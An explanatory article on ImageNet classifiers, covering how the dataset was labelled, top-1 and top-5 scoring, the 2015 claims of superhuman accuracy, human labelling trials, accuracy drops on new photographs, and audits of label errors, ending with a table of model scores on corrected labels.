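# Superhuman ImageNet accuracy and the failures of image classifiers on new images

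## ImageNet and what its accuracy figure measures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are computer programs that name what a picture shows. A yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), used it from 2010 to 2017 and became the main test of progress in computer vision. In 2015 several teams reported classifiers that made fewer errors on this test than a person. Later studies found that classifiers of the same kind are less accurate on newly gathered photographs, and that they often rely on an object's texture or background where people rely on its shape. The two results are compatible, partly because of how ImageNet's makers chose its pictures and counted right answers.

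A classifier works from a fixed list of names, called classes. Its input is a grid of numbers, the colour values of the pixels, and its output is one score per class. The class with the highest score is its first guess. The classifier computes the scores through a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable constants, called parameters. The neural network that won the contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters, far too many to set by hand, so they are set by training. Training starts from random values, runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the scores fall short of favouring the right classes, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the shortfall. After many passes over the photographs, the scores are mostly right. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of a picture should count, so the network can recognise a mug by its outline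 or by the kitchen counter under it, if counters appear often enough in pictures of mugs.

### How the photographs got their labels

Training of this sort needs many labelled pictures, and few were available before ImageNet. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest in 2010, had 20 classes and about 20,000 images. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of the nouns in WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree. For example, husky is under working dog, which is under dog.

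For each concept, the ImageNet team searched for its synonyms on several image search engines. A poster from ImageNet (2009) lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Because the engines returned at most a few hundred or a thousand pictures per query, the team also ran queries that added words for broader categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

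To sort them, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a set of candidates with the definition of one class and marked the pictures that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. Deng and colleagues estimated, for example, that two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat.

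The workers saw the name first and confirmed or rejected it, rather than looking at a picture and naming it themselves. A photograph that came up in a search for "desk" and did contain a desk was labelled "desk", whatever else was in it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, but whose only official label is "computer mouse".

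By August 2014, the full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) used a subset of 1,000 classes, chosen so that no class is a subtype of another. Researchers who quote "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always mean accuracy on this subset, also called ImageNet-1k. At first the organisers drew the classes at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has not changed since. It contains 120 dog breeds, about one class in eight.

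The photographs fall into separate sets with separate uses:

- The training set, about 1.2 million images, is the material from which the parameters take their values. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 pictures.
- The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. Researchers use it to choose between versions of a classifier.
- The test set has 100,000 images, 100 per class, and serves for the final score. The organisers kept its labels secret. Teams uploaded their predictions to a server, which did the marking.

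The training images came directly from the existing database. For the validation and test sets, the organisers collected new images by the same method and split them at random between the two. They checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, though later audits of the validation set found a much higher rate of labelling errors.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Each ImageNet picture has only one official label, which makes answers hard to mark when the picture shows several objects. For example, a photograph labelled "desk" might show a laptop and a coffee mug on the desk, and both are also ImageNet classes. If a classifier ranks "laptop" first, "desk" second and "coffee mug" third, its answer is wrong under top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, but right under top-5 accuracy, which accepts the official label anywhere among the first five guesses.

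Russakovsky and colleagues adopted the top-5 rule for exactly this reason. Their own example is a picture of a strawberry and an apple with "strawberry" as its label: a classifier has no means of knowing which fruit the label refers to. If $C_i$ is the official label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ are the five guesses, the error over $N$ images is

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,C_i \notin \{c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}\}\,\right],$$

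where the bracket equals 1 if the label is missing from the guesses and 0 if it is there. Accuracy is one minus the error. Top-1 error is the same sum with only $c_{i1}$ in the braces.

Allowing five guesses only partly solves this problem. A classifier could answer the desk picture with "laptop", "notebook computer", "coffee mug", "computer mouse" and "computer keyboard". If the picture also shows a mouse, all five names are defensible (ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers), but the answer still counts as an error under both rules because none of them is the assigned label. The top-5 rule can also be lenient, since a classifier that cannot tell five similar terrier breeds apart may get full credit by listing all five.

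Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can differ widely for the same classifier. The best model that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96%. Anyone comparing scores from different years has to check which one is reported, because the contest ranked entries by top-5 accuracy from 2012 on, while most later papers report top-1.

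### The record from 2012 to 2026

The winners of the first two contests, in 2010 and 2011, used hand-designed measurements of edges, colour and texture, and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, whose error was almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Nearly all the 2013 entrants used networks of that type.

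| Year | Winning entry | Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft Research | 3.57% |

The images and classes did not change over these four years, so the figures are comparable. The 2015 result, reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), came from an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores the team combined. The networks had up to 152 layers. The ensemble's error rate was below the 5.1% that *Deep Image* (2015), a paper on another classifier, quotes as the human error rate. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers ended the contest that July.

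ImageNet accuracy figures are averages over 1,000 classes that vary widely in difficulty. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry achieved between 2012 and 2014. On 121 classes, including red fox and stingray, at least one entry got every test picture right. On the hardest class the best result was 59%, and the hard classes included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. An overall error of a few per cent is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy on individual classes.

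ImageNet outlived its contest. Volkov and colleagues still describe top-1 accuracy on it as the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, normally measured on the validation set, whose labels are public. By that measure AlexNet scores 56.5%, the widely used ResNet-50 76.1% and ConvNeXt-Base, a design from 2022, 84.1%, as listed in *MAPS* (2026). The strongest classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, reached 91.3% on the original labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that was not built for this task, reached 72.5%. (They left out the 1,886 images that show none of the 1,000 classes, and accepted either name where two classes mean the same thing.)

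Much of the current work with ImageNet compares network designs, and the margins are small. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet alone, against 85.5% for the best earlier design in its comparison. The largest version of the network in *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) beats its closest rival by 0.4 percentage points, or about 200 photographs out of 50,000.

### From a test score to a claim about new pictures

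A classifier's score on those 50,000 photographs matters mainly as a forecast of how it will do on other pictures, and statistics supports such a forecast under certain conditions. Suppose the test set is a random draw from an endless supply $D$ of labelled pictures, which statisticians call a distribution. If a classifier errs on a share $p$ of the pictures in $D$, its error on $N$ randomly drawn ones will typically differ from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For GoogLeNet, with an error of 6.66% on 100,000 images, that is 0.08 of a percentage point, so chance in the draw hardly affects the score on a test of this size. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times and found a similarly small uncertainty, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 6.40% to 6.92%.

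The narrow interval is valid only if the test images had no influence on the classifier. Secret labels guarded against such influence during the contest. The public validation set offers less protection because, as Recht and colleagues observe, researchers in most papers both develop and test their models on it.

It also presupposes that the new pictures come from $D$. If they don't, testing on more images from $D$ won't help. Suppose that 95 of every 100 mug pictures in $D$ show the mug upright and from the side, and that a classifier gets all of these right and all the others wrong. Its accuracy on mugs is 95%, and it will stay at 95% however many more pictures are drawn from $D$. On pictures from a dishwasher, where half of the mugs lie on their sides, its accuracy drops to 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A systematic difference of this kind between the data used to train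 and test a model and the data it receives later is called distribution shift. Recht and colleagues call the resulting difference in a model's error between the old supply of pictures and the new one the "distribution gap".

For ImageNet, $D$ consists of photographs that people had put on the web by about 2012, that a search engine returned for a certain noun, and that a convincing majority of paid workers accepted as showing it. This excludes pictures that the workers found doubtful. Whether a score on such pictures carries over to photos taken with a phone in someone's kitchen is an empirical question that the confidence interval doesn't address.

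Torralba and Efros (2011) raised the problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, before neural networks took over the contest. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections, including ImageNet, and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should do little better than chance, which is 8%. It got 39%, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Differences in subject matter, such as city streets in one collection and countryside in another, explain part of this. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier could still name the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet tended to include racing cars.

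They also trained a classifier on each of six image collections to find pictures containing cars, then tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when the pictures that contain cars are ranked near the top. Scores averaged 53.4% on the collection a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the other five. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet and averaged 34.4% on the others.

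The size of these drops should be read with caution, because Torralba and Efros used older methods and only 500 car pictures per collection, and because collections differ in difficulty as well as in bias. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), largely because two of the others were easy. The finding that collections have recognisable signatures has held up better than any single number. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* trained a modern neural network to tell which of three much larger and more varied collections a picture came from. The network was right on 84.7% of pictures it had not been trained on, compared with 33% for guessing.

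## Trials of people against classifiers on ImageNet

ImageNet's makers did not at first publish a human error rate to compare with the networks' scores. The 5.1% figure that researchers have quoted since comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who in 2014 worked in the Stanford lab that organised the ImageNet contest. GoogLeNet had just won that year's round with a top-5 error of 6.7%. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains that he needed a person's score on the same task to make sense of this result.

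A person can make errors on ImageNet even though people supplied the labels, because the labelers had an easier task. They only confirmed or rejected one name at a time, while Karpathy, like the networks, had to choose from 1,000. Choosing "kelpie" for a picture, for example, requires ruling out 119 other breeds of dog.

### Where the 5.1% came from

Karpathy built a web page that showed a photograph next to a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures from the training set beside each name. The list grouped related classes, and the labeler could search it by text. The labeler clicked on five names, so the top-5 rule applied to both people and networks.

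The task turned out to be very hard. Karpathy considered using Mechanical Turk, then paying undergraduates, and then held a labelling session for lab members, some of whom had worked with these classes for a while. They kept overlooking classes. Even when he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list from 1,000 names to about 100, error rates were as high as 13 to 15%. He decided that the most efficient way to get a person's accuracy close to GoogLeNet's was to go through the long training himself.

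The first annotator practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images. He averaged about a minute per image, though many took much less and some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator practised on 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on those images. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published both results in their paper on the contest, reported that in almost half of the second annotator's errors, the annotator had failed to spot the right class in the list.

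People with no practice do worse still. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, reports on five people who tried Karpathy's interface. They labeled 74% to 89% of the pictures correctly, with a median of 81%. They weren't a random sample, and they could take as long as they liked. Human error under the same rule therefore ranged from 5% to 26%, and practice seems to explain much of the difference.

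### Errors of knowledge and errors of sight

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the mistakes on the 1,500 images by hand and sorted them by cause. Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet 102. The table gives approximate counts for the main causes.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | n/a |
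| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | n/a |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Filter that changed colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

About 50 of Karpathy's 76 errors came from not knowing the classes well enough. For example, he might rule out "kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 example kelpies were black. More study would fix most of these errors, and few of them have much to do with eyesight. GoogLeNet was trained on the whole training set, about 1,200 pictures per class, and seldom mixed up breeds. But it missed an ant on a flower stem, a quill in someone's hand and sunglasses on a distant person. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed about 41 of its errors to causes they did not find for any of Karpathy's.

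The comparison depends heavily on the choice of classes. The dog breeds the organisers added in 2012 probably made the test harder for people in particular. Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet would presumably have been larger on a list of 1,000 household objects.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet also often failed on different images. Both were wrong on 30 images, only GoogLeNet was wrong on 72, and only Karpathy was wrong on 46. The two human annotators also made different errors. They both labeled 204 images, and on 25 of these exactly one of them was right. If an answer counts as right whenever either annotator got it, their joint error on the 204 images is 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues call this estimate "optimistic" because it assumes that someone always knows which annotator to believe. It still suggests that a group of people would make far fewer errors than one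 person, which is relevant to the following year's claims because those came from ensembles of networks.

### The announcements of February 2015

Five months after Karpathy's post, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), a Microsoft group in Beijing, reported a top-5 test error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They had changed the network's rectifier, a small function that normally turns every negative number into zero, so that it multiplied negative numbers by a factor learned in training. They had also found better random starting values for the parameters of very deep networks. They subtitled the paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification" and wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first result to do so. The same group won the contest with ResNet that December.

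The 4.94% error came from combining the scores of six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, which is higher than Karpathy's.

Google's result followed within days. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) described a way to speed up training by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers so that they have the same average and spread within each batch of photographs. One network trained this way matched the accuracy of an earlier design in a fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of such networks reached a top-5 error of 4.82% on the test set, "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", according to the abstract. However, the 2014 trial had only two raters, and the winner of the 2013 contest, with an error of 11.7%, had already beaten one of them, whose error was 12.0%.

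Microsoft publicised its result on a company blog. In *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel wrote that the system had "for the first time eclipsed the abilities of people" at sorting pictures into the contest's classes, and that "humans" had achieved an estimated 5.1% error rate in earlier experiments. The post did not mention that this figure came from a single annotator. The paper itself was more careful, and described the annotator, the practice, the 13 example pictures and the sample of 1,500.

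Kaiming He and colleagues also cautioned that their result on this dataset "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". On everyday objects, such as those in the older PASCAL VOC contest, machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. The team's own system got every test picture right in 113 classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. The team attributed such errors to pictures with several objects, small objects and classes whose members look very different from one another.

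Eckel's post repeated the warning and added an example from Jian Sun, the senior member of the team. Sun said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, while computers still made mistakes with such pairs. Computers did better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart, a pattern also seen in the 2014 error counts.

The human error rate is repeated more often than its qualifications. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the 2026 textbook, gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and credits ResNet with beating it first, although the Microsoft and Google results came about ten months earlier.

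### How much a lead of 0.16 points establishes

Karpathy's 5.1% stands for 76 errors in 1,500 images. If those images are a random draw from the test set, the usual 95% confidence interval for his error rate is

$$0.0507 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0507 \times 0.9493}{1500}} \approx 0.0507 \pm 0.0111,$$

or roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The Microsoft figure of 4.94% lies well inside it, and so does Google's 4.82%. An error rate of 4.94% on 1,500 images would mean 74 errors, two fewer than Karpathy made, and with a different draw of 1,500 images his total would typically have changed by eight or nine. To pin down one person's error rate to within 0.16 of a percentage point takes about 72,000 images. At a minute each, that is 1,200 hours of labelling.

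The evidence for Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet is stronger, because the lead was larger (1.7 points) and both had labelled the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.022, which means that two equally skilled labellers would produce a lead this large about once in 45 trials. Their test did not pair the two answers for each image. A paired test, which uses only the 118 images where exactly one of the two was right, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

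The interval accounts only for the random choice of photographs, and the choice of person makes a much bigger difference. Karpathy made this point on 14 February 2015, in a note he added to his post about the new results: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." The error rate falls with more effort and expertise. His lab mates, who had almost no training and less patience, had error rates of up to 15%, compared with his 5.1%. From the kinds of error he had made, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit.

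When machines overtook people depends on which people they are compared with. AlexNet's 16.4% error in 2012 was already lower than the 19% of the median beginner in the trial by AI Impacts. Networks passed the second annotator in 2013. ResNet's 3.57%, in December 2015, lies outside the confidence interval around Karpathy's score, so machines had overtaken him on this test by then. The 2017 winner's 2.25% is lower than Karpathy's guess for the group of experts, though nobody tested such a group under the contest's rules.

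All these figures measure agreement with the official labels, and Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the validation labels to be incorrect. A network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures may learn patterns in how people and search engines produced the labels, including their recurring mistakes, while a person who sees 13 examples per class has little chance to do so.

### Five trained labelers and a second set of photographs

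*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough trial so far, which changed the scoring, the number of people and the photographs. The scoring changed because top-1 accuracy can penalise a correct answer and top-5 accuracy can reward a vague one.

Their alternative, multi-label accuracy, allows a single guess and accepts any label that reviewers judged correct for the picture. If $S_i$ is the set of correct labels for image $i$ and $c_{i1}$ is the first guess, then

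$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,c_{i1} \in S_i\,\right].$$

The set can contain several labels because the picture shows several things, because one class includes another (an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker"), or because nobody can tell from the picture which class is right, as with a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea.

To build these sets, Shankar and colleagues collected the first guesses of 72 published networks on 40,683 images. Three of the team then spent three months marking all 182,597 distinct guesses as right or wrong. They found more than one correct label on 18.2% of the ImageNet images. For the typical network, top-1 accuracy was 8.9 percentage points lower than multi-label accuracy, and top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so top-1 and top-5 accuracy had been adequate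 for comparing networks with each other, but they were much less suitable for comparing networks with people, who don't learn the quirks of the labels.

About half of the 40,683 images came from ImageNet's validation set. The others came from ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure to gather new photographs. A person who knows what the objects look like should do equally well on both sets.

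The five labelers trained for two months, with exercises designed to address the three human weaknesses that the 2014 trial had exposed. To learn to tell breeds and species apart, they practised on sets of terriers, monkeys, insects or rays and found out after each answer whether it was right. They also consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. They could search the list of classes or browse it as a diagram to find classes they might otherwise overlook. They had 100 example pictures per class, compared with Karpathy's 13.

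For the test, Shankar and colleagues drew 1,000 images from each set, with the classes evenly represented, and shuffled them together. Each person labeled all 2,000 within 28 days. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but the hardest took up to 40 minutes, and the full set typically took 36 hours. People sometimes gave answers that no network had given, so no reviewer had judged them. All five labelers reviewed these answers afterwards, without access to their own answers and with guesses from networks mixed in.

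The table shows multi-label accuracy in per cent, first on all 1,000 classes and then on the 590 classes of inanimate objects. ResNet-50 is a standard network from 2015. AdvProp and FixResNeXt were among the best available in early 2020, and FixResNeXt had also trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. The averages are unweighted means of the five people's scores.

| | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
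|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixResNeXt | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

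On the original ImageNet photographs, the best network of 2020 was about as accurate as the five people tested. It beat two of them and slightly exceeded their average. The best person's lead of 1.8 points over the network is statistically weak (p = 0.037), especially because it compares the best of five people with the best network. This scoring gives even less support to the 2015 claims of superhuman accuracy, since Shankar and colleagues put all five people 3 to 9 points ahead of the accuracy networks had reached early that year.

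The gap between people and networks was much clearer on the new photographs. Each person's accuracy on all classes changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. On ImageNetV2, even the weakest of the five people did better than the best network. With 1,000 images in each set, chance alone can move one person's difference by about two points either way, so people's accuracy may have fallen slightly, but not by as much as the networks' did. Training on a billion extra pictures had raised FixResNeXt's accuracy on both sets but had not closed the gap between its two scores.

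People did best on objects. The sample has about 590 object pictures from each set, so person C's 99.8% on ImageNetV2 means one error, while FixResNeXt made more than 60. People's accuracy was slightly less stable between the two sets here, with person E losing 1.8 points. All five people got ten of the 2,000 images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two pictures, both of dogs, were missed by every person and every network. Karpathy's errors and GoogLeNet's had differed in the same way six years earlier.

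The trial has weaknesses, most of which Shankar and colleagues acknowledge. The five labelers co-wrote the paper, because few other people would spend so many hours learning 1,000 classes. Persons A, B and C had reviewed all the test images and their labels in the earlier stage. They stayed away from the data for six months before training began, but they may have remembered some of it. Persons D and E had never seen the images, and both scored higher than the best network on both sets, so memory can't explain the main result.

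The labelers also decided which answers were right. In borderline cases the answer key followed their own reading of the class definitions, which they had practised for months. This could have inflated their scores by an unknown amount. It would have done so on both sets of photographs, however, so the finding that people's accuracy held steady is more reliable than any single percentage in the table. The result applies only to people with long training. Shankar and colleagues left open whether the accuracy of untrained people, who would score lower, holds equally steady.

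Since then, researchers have mostly remeasured the networks and kept the 2020 figures for people. *LAION-C* (2025) includes a newer trial with people, but it used artificially distorted pictures, on which the best models now match or beat them. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) tested a network with three billion parameters on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using the labels from the 2020 study. The network's multi-label accuracy was 96.3%. A panel of five experts reviewed its 676 apparent mistakes and found that 298 were correct or unclear answers or the result of faulty labels, which raised its accuracy to 97.9% overall and 98.0% on objects.

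The network's score is slightly higher than that of the best of the five people on all classes, and about half a point below their average on objects. The comparison is loose because the network classified many more images than the people did, and the panel treated some overlapping classes as one. Both of the network's scores are also for ImageNet's original photographs, on which the best network of 2020 had already matched people. It was on the new photographs that it trailed them by five points.

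## Audits of ImageNet's labels

In 2014, the organisers checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3%. Later auditors estimated error rates of 6%, 10%, 12% and 20% for the validation set. The organisers had split one collection at random to make both sets, so the estimates must differ mostly because of how people checked the labels and what they counted as wrong.

Checking every photograph against all 1,000 names would take 50 million judgements for the validation set alone. Auditors therefore use classifiers to suggest a few names per picture, ask people which are right, and settle disagreements by vote or discussion. This process usually misses correct names that no classifier suggests, and it leaves a wrong official label in place if no person is asked to check it.

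### Audits from 2020 to 2022

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new validation labels called ReaL, short for "reassessed labels". They started with label proposals from 19 classifiers and had five experts label 256 images to find out which classifiers they could drop. Six classifiers were enough to propose 97% of the labels the experts accepted. Where all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without review. Five paid raters judged each of the other 24,889 images, with up to eight labels shown at once. A rater asked only about "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa, but is less likely to if "feather boa" is also shown.

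The raters' answers produced at least one label for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the other 3,163. The official label was among the accepted labels for 90.0% of the remaining images. The first guesses of two networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, were among them slightly more often, for 90.6% and 90.5% of the images.

Beyer and colleagues also suspected that the best networks had picked up habits of the labelling process. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Suppose a classifier recognises everything in a picture but has no idea which object the official label refers to, and so picks one of the correct names at random. If $I_c$ is the group of pictures with official label $c$, and $S_i$ is again the set of correct labels for image $i$, its expected top-1 accuracy on that class is

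$$\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i \in I_c}\frac{1}{|S_i|}.$$

Random choice would score 30% on desktop computers, but Noisy Student scored 71%. The best networks also beat random choice across the 253 ambiguous classes analyzed. However, a network that named the most prominent object would do so too, because a search for "desktop computer" tends to return pictures in which the computer is prominent. The results are therefore weaker evidence of bad habits than they seem.

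In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for errors with an algorithm. It flags an image when a network gives another class a much higher probability than the official one, after allowing for how often the network confuses the two. Using ResNet-50, it flagged 5,440 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each image showed the official class, the suggested one, both or neither. The team counted 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, as errors. Workers preferred the suggested class for only 1,428 of these. They accepted both classes for 597 and neither for 293, and reached no majority on the other 598.

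Experts then reviewed a sample that included 1,000 unflagged images and found faulty labels on 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. But more than half of these faults were in pictures that fit both the official label and another one, so the official label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding such pictures lowers the estimated error rate to about 9%.

In the same study, on the 1,428 images with a clear correction, NASNet ranked first of 34 networks by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn systematic labelling mistakes that small ones can't fit. The way they selected the images probably exaggerates the effect, because each correction is a label that ResNet-50 predicted, which gives closely related networks an advantage. Correcting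 the labels across the whole validation set left the ranking of the 34 networks largely unchanged.

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel reviewed a network's 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 pictures and judged 298 of them correct. The researchers sorted the other 378 by kind. In 64% of these, the network had confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In 14%, the picture showed something that is not among ImageNet's classes, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster. Another 14% looked like guesses from the surroundings, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The panel rated 41% of the 378, or about 155, as major mistakes, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes.

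The panel often had to investigate an image before deciding on its labels. It accepted "taxi" for a yellow car only after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and searching for what taxis there looked like. The team also found that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, each with a different label from the validation image.

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and published the result in 2026 as ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, none of them an expert on animal species, and divided the classes into 97 groups of related ones, such as terriers. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its pictures and wrote a definition of each class based on what it contained in practice, because the class names can be misleading. "Ear", for instance, means a spike of grain in WordNet, but most of the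 pictures in that class show corn.

The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it. A detector proposed boxes, and OpenCLIP, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text), proposed 20 names per picture. For difficult species, the annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs. After a reverse image search traced one photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah, they corrected the label to "sidewinder", a snake that looks nearly identical.

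At first, annotators were to box every visible object, but they kept finding things a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from context. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices at once. It also gave some image sets to several annotators without telling them that the sets were shared, compared their answers, and revised definitions where the answers differed. A second pass over all the images, with suggestions from chatbots, was still under way at publication.

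The annotators found one ImageNet class in 31,448 images, several in 16,666 (33.3%), and none in 1,886 (3.8%). For 4,150 of the images with at least one class, their answers did not include the official label. Adding the 1,886 images with no class gives 6,036, the 12% of labels that the team reports as wrong.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they define errors differently. The 20% estimate includes pictures whose label is acceptable but incomplete, and the 12% estimate includes pictures that fit no ImageNet class. Among the pictures that each audit labeled, the official label is wrong on 10.0% according to ReaL and 8.6% according to ReImageNet. Auditors disagree more about how many pictures should have several labels. Volkov and colleagues count 14.9% in ReaL and 33.3% in ReImageNet, whose annotators at first looked for every object.

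The organisers' figure of 0.3% remains an outlier, probably because many wrong labels look plausible to a person who sees one picture and one name. The original workers accepted these labels for the same reason.

Auditors also define classes differently. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the earlier audits. Of all the validation images, 57% had appeared in more than one audit, but the auditors agreed on the labels for only 33%. One ambiguous class is "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. Everyday English also uses the term for several small wild cats of South America, and the class contains both, along with many tigers.

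These choices can more than double a classifier's error rate. Volkov and colleagues relabelled 20,000 validation images that already had labels from Shankar and colleagues' 2020 trial of people and networks. EVA-02, the strongest classifier they tested, is right on 96.3% of these images by the older labels and 91.2% by the newer ones. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter definitions may have removed labels that earlier auditors accepted.

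### Scores on the corrected labels

The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent on the 48,114 images that contain an ImageNet class. The last column covers the 2,763 images with a single correct label that differs from the official one. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are chatbots that accept images. SigLIP 2 is a vision-language model that matches pictures to written class names. The other four learned the classes from ImageNet's training labels. DINOv3 uses these labels indirectly, by looking up those of the 11 most similar training pictures.

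| Model | Official labels | Corrected labels | Official label rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 35.9 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 36.3 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

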